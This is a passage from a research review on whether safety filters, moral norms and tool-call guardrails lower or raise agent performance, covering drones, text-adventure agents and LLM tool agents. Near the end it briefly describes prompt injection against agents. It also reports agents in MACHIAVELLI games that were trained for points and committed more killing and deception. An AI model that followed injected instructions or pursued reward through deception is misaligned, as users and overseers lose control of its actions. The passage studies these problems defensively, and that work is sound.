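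But the agents with the highest returns in the table flew without a filter. The plain agent scored 222 without one, 8 points more than the best filter-trained agent. This is probably because the limits interfere with the task. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set the position limits 5 percent tighter than the full extent of the figure eight, so a drone that follows the path exactly leaves the permitted area. Switching the filter on lowers the plain agent's score by 22 points, and training with the filter recovers about 14 of them.

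One comparison in the table favours a safety constraint over none. With no filter in training or the test, the agent with the smallest penalty scored 229 and the agent with no penalty scored 222. This is weak evidence, because the gap is smaller than the spread of either score and larger penalties did not help. The agent with the small penalty was also hardly safe, since it spent 78 percent of its training steps outside the limits.

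The filter-trained agents also occasionally violated the limits slightly during training, because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the limits so that the filter could always find a plan. No violations occurred in the filtered test flights.

The team then flew a real Crazyflie 2.0, a small research quadcopter. It had to complete a flat figure eight twice in 15 seconds, and the maximum return was 375. The policies had trained in a simulator with varied physics and added noise, and each flew five times with the filter on. The plain baseline scored 263.5 and the best filter-trained policy 316.1, a gain of 20 percent. But a baseline with a violation penalty of 1 scored 311.7, so an ordinary penalty gave most of the gain. The filter-trained policy with $\alpha = 10$ scored slightly less than that baseline, at 305.5. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues give no returns for real flights without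 the filter, so its effect on returns on the real drone is unknown.

The fivefold slowdown per training step depended heavily on the simulator. The simulator for the real drone also ran the drone's internal software and was already slow, so the filter raised the time per step only from about 14.4 to 16.4 milliseconds. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) speeds up the filter itself by replacing the optimization solver in a barrier-function filter with a direct formula. This considerably shortened training for an agent that had to steer around several obstacles. An earlier method had used only one barrier constraint at a time because solving for several at every training step was too slow.

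### What happens when the filter is gone

Two of the drone agents trained with the filter earned returns of only 11 and 31 out of 250 without it. They had learned to fly a drone that corrects bad commands, and removing the filter in effect changes how the drone responds. If the filter failed in flight, these agents would do far worse than agents that had never trained with it.

Alshiekh and colleagues described the problem in 2017. After their shield replaces an unsafe action, the learning algorithm can give the agent's original choice the reward that the safe substitute earned, but then unsafe choices may well become part of the best policy. It can instead punish the original choice, which discourages it but does not guarantee that it disappears. The researchers concluded that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

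The drones with larger correction penalties support the first half of this. With $\alpha = 10$, the average return was 210.7 with or without the filter, about 3 points below the best filter-trained score. A designer might gladly accept that loss for a drone that still flies when its filter fails. But the drone's returns varied far more without the filter, with a standard deviation of 50 instead of 14. Every kind of agent in the study also broke the limits at least some of the time without the filter, though larger penalties made this rarer.

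Cheng and colleagues tried to build the corrections into the agent. A second neural network learns the sum of the filter's past corrections and adds it to the policy's output, so the next round of learning starts from the corrected actions rather than the policy's original ones. They tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to balance upright without leaning more than one radian (57 degrees) either way. In the first round, the policy was poor and the filter held the pendulum at the edge of the safe region. By the last round, the pendulum went quickly to the upright position and the filter made no corrections.

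The pendulum was an easier case than the drone because its best position is in the middle of the safe region. A good policy does not need to push against the limits, whereas the drone's path runs through them.

### A theorem about the best safe policy

Oh and colleagues proved that an agent that trains with a perfect safety filter ends up no worse than one that takes the safety limits into account directly.

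Their proof uses $\Omega^*$, the largest set of states from which some policy can keep the agent safe forever. A car about to hit a wall at high speed is outside $\Omega^*$ even though it has not crashed yet. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in $\Omega^*$, and $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of safe actions in state $s$. A *perfect filter* $\phi$ replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged.

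The *filtered decision process* is the original task with this filter built into the environment. The agent may choose any action $a$, but the environment carries out $\phi(s,a)$. The theorem makes three claims about it:

- The agent stays safe throughout training, whatever its policy.
- A learning algorithm that would converge on an ordinary task of this kind also converges on the filtered one.
- If a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered task, then the same policy and filter together are within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy in the original task.

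The first claim follows from the definition of the filter if every episode starts in $\Omega^*$. The second holds because the filtered task is an ordinary decision process. This requires the rewards to be bounded and the environment, rewards and filter not to change over time. The algorithm's usual conditions, such as enough exploration, must also hold with the filter on.

For the third claim, let $V(s)$ be the best return the agent can still collect from state $s$. The best choice in the filtered task has the value

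$$\max_{a}\Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)\big] \Big\} = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, a\big] \Big\}.$$

On the left, the agent picks from all actions and the filter converts its pick into a safe one, while on the right, the agent picks only from the safe actions. The two sides are equal because the filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. The best returns in both tasks therefore satisfy the same equation, which has only one solution because $\gamma < 1$, so the best returns are the same.

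The theorem compares the agent with the best *safe* policy. An unsafe policy may earn more reward, so the pruning error remains. Oh and colleagues write that their result resolves the misconception that enforcing safety "inevitably limits the agent's attainable performance". Their claim is correct if the agent must be safe anyway, but not as a comparison with an unconstrained agent.

In a small experiment in *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), an object moves along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward is highest 2 units away. The best safe controller, which could be computed exactly, had a return of −219.4. An agent trained through the learned filter nearly matched it, at −220.6. Another agent, trained with a badly adjusted filter, broke the limit from every start and scored −187.5, well above the best safe controller.

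The theorem is also limited to where learning ends up. Oh and colleagues leave the rate of learning to future work, so any claim that filters make learning faster needs experimental evidence.

### Faster on one driving task, about even on another

Oh and colleagues ran experiments on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated safety problems. In Circle, a small car earns reward for driving fast along a circle while staying inside four walls. In Goal, it drives to a fixed point while avoiding the walls and four pillars.

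They built two approximate filters, which share a fallback policy that tries to keep the car safe. The *value-based* filter hands control to the fallback policy when a neural network estimates that the situation is unsafe. The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It accepts the action only if the simulated car stops without hitting anything, since a stationary car is safe. The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in any of the five runs on either task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than the methods without a filter.

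On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned substantially faster than the others and reached a higher final return. The agent with the value-based filter reached about the same final return as the ordinary agent, whose only safety measure was ending the episode after a violation. On Goal, both filtered agents and the ordinary agent reached similar returns.

Oh and colleagues suggest that the shape of the tasks explains this. In Circle, a car that tries to go faster around the circle keeps running into the walls, so a filter removes a lot of wasted practice. In Goal, the shortest route often misses the obstacles anyway, so the filter has little to remove. This explanation seems plausible and fits the idea of pruned exploration, but they did not test it, for example by moving the walls in Circle further away.

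The filters also relied on a large amount of uncounted simulator training. The fallback policy had already trained for 2 million steps, 20 times the budget of 100,000 steps on Goal and 13 times the 150,000 on Circle. The rollout-based filter simulates up to 100 steps for each step the car takes, so it also needs a working simulator during training.

This means that the experiment doesn't show a saving in total simulator steps. The zero violations still stand, and this doesn't fully explain the higher return on Circle, because the ordinary agent had stopped improving before its budget ran out. Someone who trains many policies with one filter could still save steps, since the filter can be reused as long as the machine and its hazards stay the same.

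### When a crash ends the lesson

A filter can help a lot when a violation ends the episode and rewards are rare. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a simulated spaceship that earned 1,000 points for reaching a target and nothing before that. Touching a wall ended the episode.

Their filter was a *safety layer*, a short calculation applied to the policy's actions. It uses a simple model of how each action changes the distance to the walls, and adjusts the action as little as possible to keep that distance above a minimum. The layer predicts only one step ahead, so they set the minimum a little above zero to give the ship room to brake.

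With the safety layer, the spaceship quickly learned to reach the target and touched no walls in ten runs. Without it, the agent failed to learn a reasonable policy in either of the two spaceship tasks, because crashes kept ending its episodes before it found the target. Replacing the safety layer with a 1,000-point penalty for going near the walls made the returns strongly negative and did not lead the agent to the target.

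In Dalal and colleagues' comparison, the unconstrained agent's episode ended when it hit a wall, so part of the safety layer's benefit came from longer episodes. An unconstrained agent that could bounce off the walls and continue might also have found the target. Training the layer's model also took 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, which the learning curves do not include. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried the method on their drone, it failed to converge.

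The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues had a similar but weaker effect on a simulated car that had to drive around a block. A crash reduced the car's reward and sent it back to the start. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one kept improving but was still crashing when the experiment ended. On a small grid with bombs, they gave an unshielded agent a large penalty for unsafe moves. The agent learned no faster with the penalty and never reached the top score, although the shielded agent did.

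Cheng and colleagues found gains of this kind on the pendulum, even though the filter's model had errors of 40 percent in the pendulum's mass and length. Agents with the filter got close to the best return very quickly. The same algorithms without it sometimes found an equally good controller, but more slowly and less reliably. In a second task, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars in heavy traffic and had to save fuel without getting too close to the others. One of the two learning algorithms did better with the filter. The other never learned to drive well, although the filter still prevented every violation.

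These two tasks offer the closest to a fair comparison with an unconstrained agent, and the filtered agents did better on average in both. The unfiltered agents occasionally did just as well, so the filter's benefit seems to be that agents find a good policy more reliably. However, the reward in the traffic task already penalised driving within 3 metres of another car, so avoiding collisions was part of the score.

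Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that in earlier studies, including the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, training with a safety filter improved sample efficiency and occasionally improved final performance.

### Newer tests on larger robots

Two studies from 2026 also compared training with a filter to adding one afterwards, but on harder problems, and both found a much bigger gap than the drone study had. Zhang and colleagues used a version of the Circle task with a filter that learns alongside the policy. Agents trained with the filter had an average return of 19.2, compared with 9.0 when the filter was added only after training. There were only three runs of each, and returns varied a lot when the filter was added afterwards (standard deviation 5.2).

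In *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), pairs of simulated four-legged robots raced to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot lost at once if it fell over, left the field or caused a collision. Robots trained with a safety filter won 76.5 percent of their games. Robots trained with four other methods, which used penalties, cost budgets or early termination, won between 37 and 56 percent. Giving these robots the same filter during the test made them safer but hardly changed their results, and the best of them won 53.5 percent.

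In a second version of the game, one robot attacked and the other defended. Robots trained with early termination won 68 percent of their games without the filter but only 46 percent when it was added after training, and the filter did not make them safer. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe moves, so the filter keeps interrupting them.

A violation loses the game, so the win rate partly measures safety. But safety can't fully explain the win rates in the first version of the game. One of the late-filter rivals avoided violations in 91.5 percent of its games, slightly more often than the filter-trained robots, but won only 44.6 percent. The experiment still has no truly unconstrained baseline, because no robot could win by ignoring the rules.

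Wu and colleagues also tried the attacking and defending game on a real robot against a person. The filter-trained robot succeeded in seven of ten rounds in each role. The best competing method, which ran without a filter, succeeded in five as attacker and six as defender. With so few rounds, those differences could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues compared filter-trained and unfiltered versions of a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk near areas reserved for people. The filter-trained robot stayed out of those areas in 99.95 percent of its walks, compared with 80.4 percent for the unfiltered robot, but its return was about 3 percent lower (2,365 versus 2,428).

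Adding a filter only after training also came close to matching the filter-trained robot in this task. Zhang and colleagues put a simpler barrier-function filter, which adjusted only the commanded walking speed and direction, on the walking policy trained without a filter. At its strictest settings, this filter matched the filter-trained robot's safety, but the return was at most 2,182. At a looser setting, it kept 99.71 percent of walks safe with a return of 2,362, practically the same as the filter-trained robot's. Training through the filter therefore mattered much less here than in the robot game, perhaps because the corrections were small enough that the old policy still worked.

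The filter reduced the return more when the humanoid received a push at the start of each episode. The unfiltered robot then entered a reserved area in nearly four out of five episodes, with a return of 123. The filter-trained robot stayed out in 85 percent of episodes, but its return fell to 80. After a hard push, it fell away from the reserved area instead of keeping its balance. Zhang and colleagues count a fall as acceptable because they define safety as protecting people, while the task reward is for staying on course. The barrier-function filter at its strictest setting kept the robot out in almost as many episodes, 84.5 percent, with a return of 115.5.

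Learned filters can be too strict or too lenient. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that without a term to discourage unnecessary corrections, its filter tended to become too strict and lowered the final return. When Zhang and colleagues cut the weight on safety in their filter's training to a quarter, the safety rate in the task with the object on a line fell from 100 percent to almost zero, while the return rose from −220.6 to −208.2.

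## Do moral norms help agents play text games?

The filters in the robot experiments enforced physical limits, such as a wall or a maximum tilt. Other researchers have given agents moral norms, in the form of knowledge about what people find acceptable, and tested them on text adventure games. These norms usually reduce harmful behaviour, and they lower the agent's score only slightly in games that mostly don't reward harm. There is less evidence that they raise the score. The best-known gain is the "4%" reported for an agent called GALAD, which is a rise from 3.62 to 3.76 percent of the game completed. The experiment also had no agent with the same training data but no norms for comparison.

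### Text adventures as a test

In a text adventure, the player reads a description of a scene, types a command such as "open window" and reads what happens. Points are rare and usually come from solving a puzzle or reaching a new place. The game gives no list of commands, so the number of possible actions is huge. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) puts it at around $10^{14}$ per step for *Zork I*. Nearly all of these commands are nonsense or do nothing, so an agent could benefit a lot from knowing which ones to ignore.

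*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) turned 25 games by Infocom, a leading 1980s publisher, into a benchmark for moral behaviour. Over six months, computer science students read more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marked every event that was good or bad for the player or for others. Each label has a severity from 1 to 3. Theft is a 2 and murder is a 3, regardless of the reason. In ordinary training, the agent never sees these labels, and its reward is the game's own score.

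In expert walkthroughs that reach the maximum score, 17.2 percent of the rewarded actions were labeled immoral. In *Zork I*, for example, the player breaks into a house and earns points for reaching the kitchen.

CALM, the standard agent without norms, uses a small language model trained on transcripts of human play to propose plausible commands, and a reinforcement learner to identify which of them earn points. Hendrycks and colleagues started CALM at five different places in each game, and on average it earned 3.68 percent of the remaining points.

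They then added norms in the form of a second language model, which had learned from examples of everyday moral judgements. This model gives each proposed command $a$ an immorality score $f(a)$. If the score is above a threshold $\tau$, the agent lowers its estimate $Q$ of the command's value:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - 10 \cdot \mathbb{1}[f(a) > \tau].$$

This method, called *policy shaping*, changes the agent's choices rather than its reward. A deduction of 10 effectively bans the command. The resulting agent, CMPS, completed 3.64 percent, almost the same as before, while its harm score fell from 3.13 to 1.90. It did better than CALM in 13 games and worse in 11.

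### How GALAD works

CMPS judges commands while it plays. GALAD instead builds the norms into the model that proposes the commands, before the agent starts learning a game:

1. Ammanabrolu and colleagues collected transcripts from two sources. One contains human play of over 500 games, and the other contains play by programs that know the games perfectly. They excluded the Jiminy Cricket games. Each training example pairs a scene $c$ with the command $a$ that the player typed.
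2. Delphi, a model with 11 billion parameters that had learned from 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations, estimated how likely each command was to be bad in its context.
3. A language model about a hundredth of Delphi's size learned to produce the command from the scene, with less weight on the examples that Delphi rated as bad.
4. In a new game, this small model proposes commands and a reinforcement learner chooses among them to maximize the score. Delphi is no longer involved.

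The third step uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\big(1 - P(\text{bad} \mid c, a)\big)\,\big(-\log P_\theta(a \mid c)\big).$$

The last factor is the usual loss for training a language model. It is large when the small model, with parameters $\theta$, gives a low probability to the command the player typed. The middle factor applies the norms, and $\lambda$ is a constant. If Delphi gives "steal the painting" a 90 percent chance of being bad, the middle factor makes that example count a tenth as much as a harmless one.

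Under this scheme, the small model proposes harmful commands less often, but nothing forbids them. The agent can only choose from the commands on its list, so the norms work like an action mask that can still let harmful commands through.

Distilling Delphi into a smaller model also saves time. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues used a reduced version of Delphi to judge commands during play, the agent took up to five times as long as GALAD.

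### A gain of 0.14 percentage points

Ammanabrolu and colleagues trained every agent from five starting points in each of 25 games. Their harm score ignores severity, because people who read the scenes in context often disagreed with the original severity labels. The results include several variants of GALAD, which the next part discusses:

| Agent | Training transcripts | Norms | Game completed | Harm score |
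|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | Human play | None | 3.48% | 2.35 |
| CMPS | Human play | Policy shaping | 3.39% | 1.48 |
| CMPS+ | Both sources | Policy shaping | 3.62% | 2.16 |
| GALAD | Both sources | In the proposals | 3.76% | 1.26 |
| GALAD, reversed | Both sources | Reversed, in the proposals | 3.49% | 2.20 |
| GALAD with penalty | Both sources | Proposals and reward | 2.45% | 1.53 |
| GALAD with shaping | Both sources | Proposals and policy shaping | 3.54% | 1.33 |
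| GALAD with perfect feedback | Both sources | Proposals and true labels | 3.52% | 0.45 |

GALAD's 4 percent gain is relative to CMPS+, the next best agent at completing games. The paper also reports a 25 percent reduction in harm, but that figure is relative to CMPS, the next least harmful agent, and measures harm per percentage point completed (0.33 instead of 0.44). GALAD's harm score itself was 15 percent lower than that of CMPS (1.26 instead of 1.48).

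The gain in completion is uneven. GALAD beat CMPS+ in 12 games, lost in 12 and tied in one. Its advantage came from *Moonmist*, where completion rose from 8.21 to 10.85 percent, and *Starcross*, where it rose from slightly below zero to 1.30 percent. Without these two games, GALAD would be very slightly behind. The harm score in *Moonmist* also fell, from 5.95 to 1.68, but in *Starcross* it was slightly higher than for CMPS+, so less harmful behaviour doesn't explain the gain in completion there.

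Some of the baseline figures are also odd. CMPS+ and CALM have the same completion to two decimal places in seven games, including all three *Zork* games, which is surprising because the two agents have different training data and different norms. CALM's figures also match those of Hendrycks and colleagues in all 24 games the two studies share, which suggests that they come from the earlier study. (CALM's average is lower here only because the 25th game is different.) These details matter because the lead is 0.14 points and the standard deviations between runs are up to 0.1.

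### Did the norms cause it?

Measuring what the norms contributed would require comparing GALAD with an agent that learned from both sets of transcripts, weighted every example equally, and used no norms during play. The study included no such agent. CALM used no norms, but it learned from only about a third as many examples. CMPS+ learned from the same transcripts as GALAD but applied norms in a different way, so it is a rival safety method rather than an unconstrained baseline.

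The additional transcripts may well have mattered more than the norms. They raised CMPS's completion rate by 0.23 percentage points, from 3.39 to 3.62 percent. If they had done the same for CALM, an agent without norms would have completed about 3.71 percent, and GALAD's lead would have shrunk to 0.05 points. This estimate is rough, since extra data might help the two agents by different amounts.

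In one variant of GALAD, reversing the weights so that the small model favoured harmful commands lowered completion from 3.76 to 3.49 percent. Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude that altruistic behaviour is sometimes necessary for doing well in these games. Both versions used the same transcripts, so the direction of the weighting seems to matter. But this compares good norms with bad ones, and the bad ones could have lowered completion themselves. Most useful commands in a text game, such as "go north" or "take lamp", are morally neutral, and a model that learns mainly from harmful examples may get too little practice with them.

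One variant banned commands according to the benchmark's true moral labels and completed only 3.52 percent. This suggests that the gain didn't come from avoiding harm, because this agent should then have done best. Hendrycks and colleagues had found the same pattern: 3.68 percent with no norms, 3.64 with an imperfect moral model and 3.52 with the true labels. This is probably because some points require an immoral act, and an accurate ban blocks all such acts while an imperfect one lets some through.

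Subtracting a penalty from GALAD's reward lowered completion the most, to 2.45 percent. Ammanabrolu and colleagues argue that reward and policy shaping both make the agent pursue two goals at once, which adds noise to its learning. The size of the penalty may also matter. They used a weight of 10, while Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted 0.5 for each flagged action and saw no loss in completion, which was 3.68 percent.

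Noisy norms can also lower an agent's performance. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed the threshold from CMPS and lowered every command's value in proportion to its immorality score, completion fell from 3.64 to 3.08 percent and the harm score worsened from 1.90 to 2.42.

The one real gain over an agent with the same data and no norms came when Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the moral model with one that estimates how pleasant a situation is, and banned commands that scored too low. Its completion rate was 3.96 percent, compared with 3.68 for CALM, and its harm score fell from 3.13 to 2.44. The 0.28-point gain in completion is twice GALAD's. It may be partly luck, because this was the best of several variants, but it is better evidence than the GALAD result that a norm can help an agent play. One possible explanation is that unpleasant actions often hurt the player as well.

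A smaller study, Sagar's *Patronus*, found no gain. It trained an agent on five of the games with norms based on five moral values, such as care and fairness. The agent's completion rate was 6.29 percent, compared with 6.55 for CALM, which had no norms, and 5.00 for CMPS. Changing the relative weights of the five values gave rates between 5.82 and 6.43 percent, so every version scored below CALM, though some only slightly.

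Shi, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Stay Moral and Explore*, report better task performance and less immoral behaviour on the same benchmark. Their agent learns a separate moral policy from its own past play and combines it with its task policy. However, they state the improvement relative to other value-alignment methods, so it has the same limitation as GALAD's.

### When the game rewards harm

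Suppose a shop contains a lamp and stealing it earns nothing. A norm against theft then removes a useless command from the agent's options without lowering its score. If stealing the lamp earns 10 points and there is no honest way to get them, the same norm lowers the highest score the agent can reach, a pruning error of 10 points.

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, is closer to the second case. It consists of 134 text games in which the agent picks from a short list of options, with labels for acts such as killing and deception as well as for seeking power. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, ran several agents on ten of the games. Points are a percentage of the maximum, and violations are relative to a player that chooses at random:

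| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained with norms | 27.7 | 106 |
| Trained for points, steered during the test | 15.6 | 100 |
| Steering alone | 11.9 | 95 |

In MACHIAVELLI, training for points made the agent commit 62 percent more violations than the random player. In Jiminy Cricket, CALM's harm score was only 14 percent above a random agent's (3.13 against 2.75). The benchmarks count harm differently, so they can only be compared roughly, but the gap suggests that MACHIAVELLI's rewards lead agents towards harm much more strongly. If so, an agent that avoids harm would give up more points there.

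How many points an agent loses depends on the method. The agent trained with norms used policy shaping, much like CMPS, and lost 7 percent of its points, while its violations fell by about a third. Steering an already trained agent reduced its points by 47 percent and left it with a similar number of violations.

To steer an agent, Mujtaba and colleagues mix two sets of probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{task}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{norm}}(a).$$

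$P_{\text{task}}$ comes from the trained agent. $P_{\text{norm}}$ comes from a classifier that detects one kind of violation, and it is highest for the options least likely to involve that violation. The steered agent in the table has $\alpha = 0.5$, and its scores are averages over versions that each target a different violation.

This method needs no retraining, but it probably overstates how much good behaviour lowers an agent's score. The classifier doesn't take points into account. When none of the options involves deception, a deception classifier provides little basis for choosing among them, yet it still determines half of the agent's choice. A safety filter would leave the agent's harmless choices unchanged. With $\alpha = 1$, the agent scored no better than the random player.

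Steering an agent away from one wrong can also lead it to commit another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that agents that killed less tended to deceive more, probably because the games often offer deception as a milder alternative to killing.

Jiminy Cricket and MACHIAVELLI differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) varies the rule within a single game, Craftax, a survival game without text. An unconstrained agent scored 37.1 and, in 95 percent of episodes, killed at least one harmless animal, an easy source of food. Agents that almost never killed these animals scored about 31, or 16 percent less, although they could have farmed instead. The drop in score was about the same for every training method tested.

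Another rule prohibited killing enemies from a distance, which the unconstrained agent hardly ever did. An agent trained to obey this rule strictly scored 36.7, well within the margin of error of the unconstrained score. The same kind of agent in the same game lost many points under the previous rule, because breaking that rule earned points.

Judging each action separately against a norm can also make an agent behave worse over a whole game. Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics in Action*, describe a choice between an innocent action that leads only to harmful, poorly rewarded options and a mildly immoral one that leads to a better path. For example, a player might have to be rude to someone to save their life. CMPS-style policy shaping bans the rude remark. Li and colleagues instead train a network to predict the immorality that will follow from an action and limit that predicted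 immorality, so the agent can commit a small wrong to avoid larger ones.

### Agents that get further

GALAD and the agents compared with it completed less than 4 percent of their games, so their results are weak evidence about skilled players. Norms might reduce a skilled player's performance more, because it has less to gain from a shorter list of commands and reaches more of the points where the game requires harm. The expert walkthroughs in Jiminy Cricket had an average harm score of 14.12, compared with 3.13 for CALM, although they contained few unnecessary immoral acts.

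Language models have since got much further in these games. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 Infocom games using the moral labels from Jiminy Cricket. GPT-5 reached 37.8 percent without hints and 70.0 percent with the original hint booklets. These figures are not comparable with GALAD's because they measure progress through the main story and the models could return to saved positions.

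More progress did not always mean more harm. Without hints, Grok 4 and o3 made almost the same progress (31.2 and 30.9 percent), but Grok 4's harm score was 30.4 and o3's was 18.7. With hints, o3 nearly doubled its progress to 60.4 percent, while its harm score fell slightly to 17.2. Much of the harm at that level of play was therefore avoidable, and a strong player would lose few points under a norm that prevented only the avoidable part.

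## Do checks on tool calls help language-model agents finish their tasks?

A bad command in a text game usually only wastes a turn, but a bad tool call by an airline assistant can cancel someone's ticket. Hong and colleagues found that guardrails written as ordinary code raised task success on all three benchmarks they tested. Much of that gain probably comes from how the benchmarks score rule violations. Guardrails that rely on a second language model tend to lower success when they simply stop the agent. If they instead explain the problem and let the agent continue, they can raise success, mostly when someone is attacking the agent.

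### Checks made by code and by a second model

A tool-using agent is a language model run in a loop. A program gives the model its instructions, a list of tools and the conversation so far, and the model outputs a message or a tool call. If the output is a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. A guardrail checks a tool call before the program runs the tool.

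A *coded guardrail*, which Hong and colleagues call symbolic, is a short piece of ordinary software. For example, it can check that a ticket belongs to the customer before a cancellation goes through. It always gives the same result in the same circumstances, so it can rule an action out completely.

A *model-based guardrail* uses a second language model to judge whether a tool call looks safe. This works for rules that are hard to write as code, but the second model makes mistakes. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o judge 1,220 tool calls, of which 352 were unsafe. It caught all the unsafe calls, but its accuracy of 56 percent means it also flagged about 62 percent of the harmless ones.

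Hong and colleagues reviewed the rules for an airline assistant, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant, and judged that code could enforce 74 percent of them. Nearly all of those needed only a simple check. Code could not enforce, for example, a rule against offering compensation to customers who have not explicitly asked for it, because someone has to judge what counts as asking.

### One blocked call

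Take the airline assistant that must not cancel a flight already flown. A customer asks it to cancel two trips, and the first flight left last week. With a coded guardrail, the conversation might go like this:

1. The model calls the cancellation tool for last week's trip.
2. The guardrail looks up the booking, sees that the flight has left and refuses to run the cancellation.
3. It returns an error saying that the call failed because the rules forbid cancelling a flight after departure.
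4. The model reads the error, tells the customer that the first trip can't be cancelled and goes on to cancel the second.

Without the guardrail, the first cancellation would go through, and the model would see no sign of its mistake in the tool's reply.

An error can also lead the agent to try another way of doing what the customer wants. In an example from *τ-bench*, a customer asks to change a basic economy flight, which the rules forbid. The correct solution is to offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one.

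### Coded guardrails on three benchmarks

Hong and colleagues put the full rules in every agent's prompt and then ran each benchmark with and without coded guardrails. A second language model played the user. The "rule broken" column counts only violations that their guardrails could have stopped:

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks | Rule broken, no guardrail | Success without | Success with | p-value |
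|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| Car assistant | GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% | below 0.01 |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% | below 0.01 |

Success rose in every row, but the medical result depends on the baseline. The original medical benchmark gives agents two general-purpose tools for sending web requests. Hong and colleagues replaced these with eight specific tools, and success fell from 64 to 59 percent. Adding guardrails to the eight tools raised it to 67 percent, only 3 points higher than with the original two tools ($p = 0.27$).

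The guardrails also changed some of the tools. Six of the 16 airline tools and six of the eight medical tools required extra information, such as the customer's ID when cancelling a ticket. Having to supply it might make an agent look things up more carefully, even if the guardrail never blocks anything. The car assistant's tools required no extra information, so that comparison better isolates the effect of the checks.

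Coded rules could also help by leaving the model with less to attend to. *Policy as Code* (2026) describes an in-car agent whose tools contain the rules, so the model needs no attention to follow them. Hong and colleagues' experiment does not test this benefit, because they left all the rules in the prompt even when the guardrails made them redundant, so their agents had just as much to read.

### Does the score already punish broken rules?

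On the airline tasks, a forbidden change to the database normally counts as a failure, so a guardrail that prevents one removes a reason for failing. But the agent often failed anyway. Without guardrails, GPT-4o broke an enforceable rule in 26 of its 50 runs, yet with them it completed only six more tasks. GPT-5 broke such a rule in at least ten runs without guardrails and completed one more task with them.

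Scores based on the final database also miss some violations. As *τ-bench* notes, an agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm has broken the rules but can still get full marks. A guardrail that requires confirmation makes the agent safer without raising its score.

The car benchmark, CAR-bench, counts violations more directly. *TRACE* (2026) describes it as an assistant with 58 tools and 19 rules. According to Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, a task counts as a success only if the agent also follows the rules. Hong and colleagues report that 83 percent of runs did so without guardrails and 97 percent with them. Among the runs that followed the rules, the success rate was therefore

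$$\frac{59}{83} \approx 71\% \text{ without guardrails and } \frac{72}{97} \approx 74\% \text{ with them.}$$

This suggests that most of the 13-point gain came from more runs following the rules, and little from agents getting better at the rest of the task. The gain is still useful. A run that stopped at the forbidden call would usually have failed, so the agents must often have gone on to finish the task in a permitted way.

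The medical benchmark is different because it had no safety rules of its own. Hong and colleagues used language models to generate a set, and none of the 300 tasks gives the agent a reason to break them. The success measure existed before the rules, so it can't have counted violations as failures. That makes the 8-point gain harder to dismiss as a scoring effect, but most of this gain disappears in a comparison with the original tools.

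Bouchekir and colleagues tested a more elaborate system on CAR-bench. When the agent turns on the air conditioning, one rule requires it to close any window that is more than 20 percent open. If the agent leaves out this step, the guardrail code stops the mistake, identifies which windows are affected, and gives the agent the exact calls that would close them.

Their agent succeeded in 66.7 percent of single attempts, compared with 60.0 percent for the organizers' baseline. With 30 tasks and three attempts at each, that is a difference of six attempts out of 90. The agent also used more than four times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and took 19.2 seconds per turn instead of 3.2. Some of the gain may come from this extra work, since the system also uses a second model to review uncertain problems.

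### Stopping the agent or correcting it

Early work on tool safety mostly measured what could go wrong. *ToolEmu* (2023) used a language model to imitate the tools, which exposed dangerous mistakes without causing real damage. *TrustAgent* (2024) checked an agent's plans against written safety rules and reported that the agent became more helpful as well as safer. *AgentDojo* (2024) tested defences against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. It found that several defences raised the success rate even on tasks with no attack, perhaps because they put more emphasis on the user's original request, while a detector with many false alarms lowered that rate.

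Mou and colleagues compared stopping an agent with correcting it. They trained a guard model to judge, from the conversation and the proposed tool call, whether the user's request was harmful and whether the call was linked to an attack. In one setup, which also filtered the agent's inputs, an alarm ended the run. In the other, the agent received the guard's analysis and could choose a different action. A third group of agents had no guard, only the sandwich defence, a simple prompt-based defence that repeats the user's request.

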